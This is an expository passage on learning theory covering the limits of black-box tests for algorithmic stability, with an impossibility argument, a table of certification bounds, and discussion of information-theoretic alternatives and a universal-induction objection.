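Without a proof that an algorithm is stable, it is nearly impossible to establish its stability at the full sample size by running it on many datasets, as Kim and Barber (2021) showed in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*.

They call an algorithm stable at sample size n if the probability is at most p that removing one example changes the prediction on a fresh input by more than a tolerance ε. This is close to hypothesis stability. They note that uniform stability is not suitable for testing because it concerns all possible datasets, not only those the distribution produces.

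A black-box test can train the algorithm on any datasets, including resampled and simulated ones, but it cannot inspect the code. Kim and Barber require that, for every algorithm and every distribution, the test certify an unstable algorithm as stable with probability at most some chosen level, such as 5%. Their simplest test splits the data into κ separate samples of size n, trains on each with and without its last example, and counts how often the prediction on a fresh input changes by more than ε.

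No valid test can do much better, for the following reason:

1. Take an algorithm that never changes its predictions by more than ε. Alter it so that it returns wild predictions whenever a sample of size n contains one particular value x*, which the test has no reason to try.
2. Alter the distribution so that a sample of size n contains x* with probability just over p. The altered algorithm is now unstable, so the test may certify it with probability at most 5%.
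3. With probability about (1 − p)^κ, the available data do not contain x*, and the test cannot tell the altered problem from the original.
4. The probability of certifying the original algorithm is therefore at most 0.05/(1 − p)^κ.

The table evaluates this limit for p = 0.01 and n = 10,000.

| Samples of size n (κ) | Labelled examples | Highest chance of certifying a perfectly stable algorithm |
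|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 1 million | 14% |
| 300 | 3 million | 100% |

With only the training sample, the best test is hardly better than certifying stability at random 5% of the time. Knowing that the algorithm returns only linear models, or even only constant ones, helps little, because the difficulty comes from not knowing how the algorithm chooses among them. Testing works much better at small sample sizes. The same 10,000 examples would be enough to test stability at n = 33, but the result would not carry over to n = 10,000 without further assumptions.

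The proof needs a value x* that will almost certainly never come up in the test, so it assumes infinitely many possible inputs or labels. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends the limits to cases with finitely many possible inputs and labels, and accounts for the computation used in training. Let B be the total number of examples fed to the algorithm over all training runs. The chance of certifying a perfectly stable algorithm is then at most 0.05/(1 − p)^(B/n), however much data there is. For 100 full training runs, that is at most 14%, the same limit as before.

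Scarce data limit what can be certified about stability unless there is enough computation to try every possible label or input. Trying both values of a yes/no label is easy, and unlabelled examples can then make up for missing labelled ones, but trying every image is impossible. Luo and Barber conclude that, when data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only method that can certify stability for every algorithm.

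These results do not affect algorithms that have been proved stable, such as ridge regression. Averaging models trained on random subsamples can also make an algorithm more stable, though it reduces accuracy somewhat. Someone who only wants to know how well a model generalises can use a test set, which takes far fewer resources than a stability test.

### Alternatives and a wider objection

Information-theoretic bounds, one of the main alternatives to stability bounds, measure how much the learned parameters depend on the sample, and they take both the algorithm and the distribution into account. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, argue that such bounds can therefore succeed where stability's worst-case requirement is too strict. But they also give an example in which uniform stability shows that an algorithm generalises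 and most existing information-theoretic bounds do not.

*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) argues for stability on practical grounds. Nobody has a usable bound on the information terms for SGD or Adam, the optimisers people use for deep networks, but one can at least analyse stability from the update rule. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) therefore extends stability from the final parameters to the whole set of parameters a run visits, and uses it to bound the largest generalisation gap over that set. The survey describes how such a stability constant can replace the information term. The approach still depends on Lipschitz losses and a form of argument stability, so it inherits the difficulties with large L and β.

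Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make a broader objection to statistical learning theory in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They argue that without assuming something about which patterns are likely, a theory can guarantee a small generalisation gap but not a low risk. Their example is an unknown function that maps 19 inputs to 19 possible values. After three observations, 19¹⁶ functions still fit the data, and one in 19 of them gives any particular value at a new input. Without a prior preference for some functions, no method can predict better than chance. They propose preferring short computer programs that may draw on all the information already available, though no computer can carry out this ideal exactly.

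Ebtekar and colleagues do not discuss algorithmic stability specifically, but the objection applies to it, since an algorithm that ignores its data is perfectly stable. The objection matters most before training, when nobody knows how low the training loss will be. After training, the loss is known, and a valid bound on the generalisation gap would turn it into a guarantee about the loss on new data, regardless of why the algorithm fitted the training data. We do not have such a bound for deep networks.
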